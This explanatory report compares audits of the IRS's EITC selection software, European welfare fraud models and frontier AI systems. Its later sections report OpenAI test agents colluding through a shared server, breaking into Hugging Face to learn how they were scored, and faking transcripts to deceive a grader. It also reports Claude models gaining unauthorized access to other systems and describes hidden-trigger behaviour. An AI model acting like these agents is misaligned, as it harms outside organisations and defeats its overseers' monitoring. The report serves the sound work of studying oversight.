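Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and moderate-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, but this didn't fully explain the gap. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as others to be audited.

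A counterfactual test of race would have shown no effect, because the mostly automated selection process didn't use race as an input. An outsider could have detected the gap among EITC claimants by surveying about 800 people per group, if the respondents were representative and correctly reported their tax audits. But the survey couldn't have shown what caused the gap.

### What the software was looking for

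In 2014 the IRS used a program called the Dependent Database to select about three-quarters of the earned income tax credit (EITC) returns it audited. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, describes how the program compares each return with custody orders and with Social Security records linking parents to newborn children. Rules flag possible errors, and a model then scores the flagged returns. The program aims to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to, rather than everyone who underpays tax.

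To see whether this aim mattered, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what the IRS would have found on returns it hadn't selected. They used 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014, in which the IRS had examined randomly chosen returns almost line by line. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample in four ways and "audited" the top 1.45%, the same share as the IRS:

| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment found |
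|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | not comparable |
| Credits wrongly claimed, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Credits wrongly claimed, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Total underpayment, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The "known" rows show what an agency could achieve with perfect predictions, which no agency has. With ordinary predictions, switching the target from credits to total underpayment still reversed the racial gap.

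The two targets lead auditors to different kinds of mistakes. In 2014 the EITC paid a family at most $6,143, which limited how much a false claim could cost the government. Hidden business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants made errors about children on about 27% of returns, compared with 16% for others. The law contributes to this difference, because a man can claim his wife's child from an earlier relationship but generally not his girlfriend's, even if he supports the child.

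Poor data probably made the gap larger. Selecting by known credit errors produced a gap of 1.08 points, while selecting by predicted errors produced a gap of 1.75 points. The birth records of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father, which makes a valid claim look suspicious.

In the simulation, the change would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold, because the share involving claimants with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of these claimants cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers found that the additional tax detected would exceed the additional cost, but an agency with a fixed staff would have to audit fewer people.

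### What the IRS changed

In September 2023 the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits focused on the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it planned to test two other selection methods and publish the results.

The division responsible for EITC audits opened 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down from 183,607 in fiscal 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model in 2024. One of the two pilots looks for false business expenses, as the study had suggested. The other uses machine learning to replace the Dependent Database's rules.

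Reducing the number of audits can narrow the gap in audit rates without making selection fairer. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audits by 53% for everyone, the rate would have fallen from 3.00% to 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.49% for other claimants. The gap would have narrowed from 1.96 to 0.92 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely to be audited. TIGTA found that the IRS had no results from its new methods yet and had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to define measures and monitor the demographics of its selections every year.

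The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) couldn't verify that explanation. The IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those using high-risk preparers. Black claimants were therefore about 1.4 times as likely as others to use one. Even if the IRS had audited only those preparers' clients, chosen at random, this would explain a ratio of 1.4, not 2.9.

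The same committee noted that Congress, GAO and the inspector general had pushed the IRS to audit more EITC claimants because they were worried about improper payments. Outside oversight can therefore contribute to a disparity if the overseers measure only one kind of error.

### What depended on the agency's consent

The IRS told members of the research team how it selected returns, and they could see nearly all the data that its EITC models used. They could publish audit rates by race, their own simulated models and the effect of changing the target. They couldn't publish details that would help taxpayers avoid selection, and the Treasury reviewed the results before publication.

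Readers therefore can't compare the simulated models with the real one. Elzayn and colleagues offer indirect evidence that they are similar, including that both produce nearly the same racial gap. That match could be a coincidence, but government documents also confirm that the Dependent Database targets credits.

This arrangement revealed more than any outside test could have, but taxpayers and academics had no right to demand it. Zaccour and colleagues observe that auditors generally get data on the audited organization's terms and warn that an organization can appear cooperative by releasing data too poor to reveal a problem. The IRS data were unusually good, but the political conditions changed when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which helps taxpayers in disputes with the IRS, also dropped a planned study of how its own cases turned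 out for different demographic groups, according to its *Determine Whether TAS Case Receipts and Outcomes Are Consistent*.

The advisory committee wanted the IRS to collect race data and invite more outside researchers. The data may be hard to collect. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, said in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that response rates had plummeted at some agencies that made the race question voluntary.

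### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

European journalists have sometimes obtained the model itself. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used software to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data through public-records requests, and published their findings in 2023.

The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs. Some inputs were caseworkers' subjective judgments, including comments on a recipient's appearance. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. The journalists ran it on realistic profiles and changed characteristics such as sex and language ability far more freely than an ordinary tester could. Being a woman, a parent, young or not fluent in Dutch could raise a person's score.

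These results showed how the model ranked people, but not how many of them had committed fraud. The model was trained on data from people the city had already chosen to investigate, so it could learn the habits of past investigators. The IRS researchers avoided this problem by using random audits.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. It used 15 inputs, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out sex, age and nationality. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* examined the project in 2025. The city gave them versions of the model and ran their tests on real applicants' data, returning only totals. The reporters therefore didn't need to see individual files, but they had to trust the city to run the tests correctly.

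The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch applicants. The city reduced this gap by reweighting the training data. But when it tested the system on about 1,600 applications in 2023, Dutch citizens and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. Smart Check also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, so the city abandoned it after spending roughly €500,000.

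Amsterdam's experience shows why a single outside audit before release isn't enough. The correction worked on past cases, but the problem reappeared in another form with new applicants. The city discovered this by running a limited pilot and comparing the results by group.

### France and Sweden

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, uses an algorithm to score more than 13 million households for the risk of overpayment. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the algorithm's source code. The agency refused to release the version then in use, arguing that this would help people evade the algorithm, but gave the group two older versions covering 2010 to 2018.

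The models used about 40 inputs. The group's analysis, published in 2023, compared the models' scores for typical households. Low income, unemployment, living in a poor neighborhood and working while receiving a disability benefit all raised the score. The models predicted overpayments, many of which result from honest mistakes, and people with irregular incomes have more complicated forms to fill in. As in the IRS case, the choice of what to predict directed investigators toward poorer people with complicated claims.

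Sweden's social insurance agency also cited the risk of evasion when it refused to describe its model for checking parents who claim benefits to care for sick children. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* got data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency. The records covered about 6,000 people investigated in 2017, including about 1,000 chosen at random. The journalists compared the random cases with those the model had selected and found in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. Their analysis didn't rely on knowing any of the model's inputs, so the agency's fear of evasion was no reason to withhold the same statistics.

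The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from several agencies and find possible fraud. It refused to disclose the system's risk model and indicators because people might adapt their behavior. In 2020, a court in The Hague held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to privacy, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to check.

### Which inputs need to stay secret

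An agency that refuses to disclose anything treats all its inputs as equally easy to manipulate. Sorting them by what a dishonest person would have to do gives a different answer:

| Input | How a person could change it | What the agency could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Expense ratios, rounded figures, filing date | Enter another number or file on another day | The general topic, but no weights or cutoffs |
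| Wages reported by an employer, custody orders, birth records | Change the facts, forge a record or get someone else to lie | The input and whether it raises the risk |
| Late or missing reports | Report honestly and on time | The input and usually its weight |
| Age, sex, country of birth | Cannot change it | The input and the results of tests for bias |

The information in the first row should be kept secret, as the example of the consultant's invented expenses shows. The agency could still let an inspector check whether the rule works equally well for different groups.

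For the second row, IRS practice supports disclosure, since the government has already revealed that it uses custody and birth records to check claims about children. A taxpayer who knows this still needs a false record to cheat, and an honest father can find out that his name is missing and have the record corrected. Disclosure is less safe if the records have known gaps, because a cheat could look for a child whose father the database doesn't list, but filling the gaps is a better remedy than secrecy.

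Someone planning a large fraud might also report punctually for a year to lower his risk score, but the agency would still get a year of accurate reports.

Even the last row carries some risk. If a dishonest 65-year-old learned that an agency rarely checks people over 60, he would know he could probably get away with a false claim. Random checks in every group would limit this risk. Households can also change who files. GAO found that some risk scores in the Dependent Database differ by sex and hadn't been updated since 2001. If an unmarried couple learned that fathers get higher scores, the mother could claim their child instead. That does no harm when the claim is valid, but it could help a couple get away with a false one.

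An inspector could run counterfactual tests of these characteristics, as the journalists did in Rotterdam, and publish the results without disclosing the rest of the model.

The most important fact in the IRS case was the decision to look for wrongly claimed credits instead of total unpaid tax, which is a goal rather than an input. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* distinguishes the people who set a system's goals from those who turn the goals into criteria, and argues that explanations must pass between them. An agency can publish its goal, and the alternatives it rejected, without revealing how to fill in a return that escapes notice. Congress and the public can then dispute the goal even if the criteria stay secret.

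### Can agencies release old models?

France's release shows that the public can learn about a system still in use from a retired model. The more closely the retired model resembles its replacement, the more useful and the riskier its release is. The US statute covers standards "used or to be used", so the IRS can withhold a retired formula if disclosing it would still seriously impair enforcement. In a later ruling in the Longs' dispute, available on Justia, the court let the IRS withhold older survey tapes because the agency had used them to develop DIF formulas.

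Age alone is a poor test of whether a scoring model can be safely released. Even a rule from 2001 is current if the IRS still uses it, but releasing a two-year-old model may be harmless if the agency has since replaced its inputs and cutoffs. The scoring model that the IRS largely replaced in 2024 may be a candidate for release, but its replacement still runs within the Dependent Database, so some of the old rules may still apply.

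Before an agency publishes an old fraud-detection model, an inspector could test how much it would help fraudsters. She would take 1,000 fraudulent returns the current model catches, alter them as little as possible until the old model would miss them, and run them through the current model again. If it still caught 950, publishing the old model would help fraudsters little. If it caught only 300, the agency should wait or remove the rules the two models share. Either way, it should wait until it has finished auditing the returns the old model scored, because the IRS generally has three years to assess more tax.

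### People wrongly flagged

Secrecy is easier to justify if a wrong flag does little harm, but a wrong flag can cost an EITC claimant a lot of money. The IRS usually audits claimants by mail and holds back the credit until the audit is finished. A claimant who doesn't respond normally loses the credit. Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits ended this way in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, according to GAO.

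The IRS counts audits in which the taxpayer never replies as successes when it calculates its "no-change rate", the share of tax audits that find nothing to correct. Suppose that of 100 people audited, 60 reply and lose some of their credit, 10 prove their claims were right, and 30 never reply. The no-change rate is 10%, but it would be 14% if the IRS counted only those who replied. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 were eligible. Since the IRS uses past results to plan new audits, it may come to select people who don't answer letters. Its research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research hadn't suggested that many nonrespondents were eligible, but they acknowledged that some probably were.

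GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without these cases, checking the reliability of the custody and birth records, and reviewing the software for bias. The IRS agreed to all six recommendations. GAO lists them all as open, and the agency's last updates date from January 2025.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much harm weak safeguards can cause. The tax authority used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It demanded that they repay years of benefits, which pushed many into serious debt. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

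To defend herself, someone in this position needs to know which fact the agency doubts, what evidence it will accept and how to reach a person who can correct a mistake, but she doesn't need the scoring formula. If the IRS wrote that it had no record of a man being a child's father, he could send a birth certificate. The letter would reveal only a check the government has already made public. The agency could also keep paying the undisputed part of a refund and try to reach people by phone before treating silence as an admission.

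## Frontier AI models: selected investigators inside the company

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems. Outsiders have mostly needed a company's invitation to investigate models that only its staff can use, or what its AI agents have recently done on its servers. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, which makes frontier models look much easier to test than a tax agency's risk scores, but public queries reveal little about these internal models and activities.

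### What public queries miss

Some models are never released to the public. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a server has to ask it, but the public version usually has filters that block such requests. A refusal therefore doesn't show what the model could do without the filters. When an agent works alone for days, the transcript of its commands and reasoning stays with the company.

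In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the early case for giving auditors more than query access. They note that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Suppose a model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a secret sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, so an auditor who tried a million a second would need about 200,000 years to test them all. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could search for the hidden behavior more directly, or retrain the model on a few examples to see whether a dangerous ability emerges. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

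Cen and Alur wrote the same year that such deep access is often unnecessary. Later work, including experiments by Goyal and colleagues, suggests that the need for it depends on the question. They also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries didn't. In another comparison, lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

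### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI didn't know until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

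Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reconstructed what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way.

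OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents all downloaded software through the same internal server, where those with impossible tasks noticed the others' requests. One agent began leaving messages by creating folders on the server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server in five days.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which would have been enough to cheat. But after reading a paper about the test, they expected a scoring program to check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, although they recognized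 in their written reasoning that it was unethical and outside their assigned task.

The agents also practiced falsifying their transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators read (7%) contain faked commands. In one, the agent appears to tell its computer to print "REAL", and the computer prints "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a better one would have been harder to notice. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people, but a false transcript would mislead an auditor too. An auditor therefore has to worry about manipulation by the system as well as by the company.

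### Six days at OpenAI's offices

On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received, how they cooperated and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice in August to fill gaps in the data.

The last visit improved the evidence most. Until then, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how the attack worked, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many agents stayed out of it. In mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

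To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. An auditor who traces all 100 can be about 95% confident that her transcripts account for at least 97% of the messages (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their sample were responsible for well over 95% of the activity, though many transcripts lacked small parts. To hide some transcripts, a company would also have had to remove the matching messages. The check was not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the messages.

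The investigators couldn't query the main model, an unreleased prototype that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't run counterfactual tests, such as replacing an impossible task with a solvable one to see whether the model still looked for ways to cheat.

The amount of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged 5 million, one person reading nonstop would need nearly 40 years to finish them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of free access. OpenAI also raised their speed limit tenfold and switched off the filters that had initially interfered with their work.

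But GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues never caught it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Using another company's model might have been safer, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's software read its confidential records.

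### What the questions and redactions left out

The seven questions didn't cover how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had requested the question of whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behavior. The investigators answered that impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. That is plausible, but without evidence about training, readers can't tell how much the test contributed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also look for root causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

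OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

The investigators accepted no fee, but they admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by knowing that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say they stand by their conclusions.

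### Why California's reporting law didn't apply

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. The breach injured nobody and occurred while the agents were being evaluated, so it seems to fall outside the definition.

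The exception for tests is narrower than this summary suggests. It applies only to models that deceive their developer in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A break-in at another company can fall well below these thresholds and still deserve an investigation.

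### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. In its 186-page August 2026 report, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based their review solely on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

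Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If they are right, the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The withheld examples also led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report this without revealing the examples, as intermediated access is supposed to allow, but the public can't check METR's judgment.

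On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The members use company equipment and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

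On November 5, METR published two assessments based on extensive nonpublic data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

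The November team saw far more than the October reviewers, who had seen only one document. But the October reviewers could publish everything they wrote about it, while the November team had to ask readers to trust its conclusions without the main evidence.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set that the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

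Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has shown that it will criticize Anthropic, concluding in May that an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). But METR's willingness to criticize doesn't answer the objection about authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

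### The White House accord and the European Commission

Outside evaluation of AI companies has so far been mostly voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that those four companies, along with Nvidia and SpaceX, have now agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026.

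The deadline for hiring auditors implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, on January 31, 2027. New York's rules for auditing hiring tools, by contrast, specify what the auditors must calculate.

The European Commission can evaluate a model without the company's invitation. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code.

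Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect the models a company sells but might have no power over an experiment like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

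The arrangements differ in how much control they leave to the company:

| | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the questions | Who can publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | Both sides, in advance | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | No fee, but OpenAI supplied computing power |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | METR, within one section of Anthropic's report | METR, unless Anthropic used its veto | METR's standard policy is to take no fee |
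| METR's embedded team | Anthropic | METR, within the agreed access | METR, after Anthropic's redactions | METR's standard policy is to take no fee |
| White House accord | The company | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | The company |
| Commission evaluation | The Commission | The Commission, within the AI Act | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission |

METR avoids one source of pressure by refusing fees, but it still depends on companies for access. An auditor may soften a report for fear of losing access, just as it might for fear of losing a client. The Commission faces neither pressure, though it will need enough experts to use its powers.

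### Why companies limit access

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Records of conversations can also contain users' private information. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary queries to copy models, extract training data and find ways around safeguards.

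Testing can do harm. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards of the public versions. More outside testers would mean more chances for such errors, so companies have good reason to restrict who can run models without safeguards. That reason doesn't apply to an auditor who only reads the logs of a past incident.

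Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to judge, because readers can't tell whether a redacted passage describes a valuable training method or an embarrassing failure. METR discloses whether redactions affected its conclusions, but this helps only if readers trust METR.

### Keeping both sides' secrets

Auditors also have reasons to keep their test questions secret. A company that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them, and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves.

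Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. They also propose legal safeguards modeled on audits in other industries, and secure research rooms similar in purpose to the secure environments that EU regulators can require for vetted researchers. These measures protect the company, but the company may be able to read the auditor's questions if her program runs on its computers.

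*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting both the company and the auditor with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The two first agree on a testing program. They check a certificate showing that the sealed area is running that program, then send in the model and the test questions, both encrypted. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1, a model whose weights anyone can download.

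The certificate can also include a fingerprint of the model. Someone would still have to check that the company uses the same model outside the test, as with the commitments that Kroll and colleagues proposed for secret decision rules. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways to break into this kind of sealed hardware.

Limiting the size of the results protects a large model's parameters well. A trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a one-megabyte report could contain at most one two-millionth of the uncompressed model. But a single sentence can reveal a training method. Investigators who use a sealed program also have to decide in advance what to measure. The investigators at OpenAI changed their analysis as they learned more, questioned nine researchers and asked for records they hadn't known they needed. To do similar work, future investigators will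 have to see some of the company's secrets and accept a legal duty to keep them.
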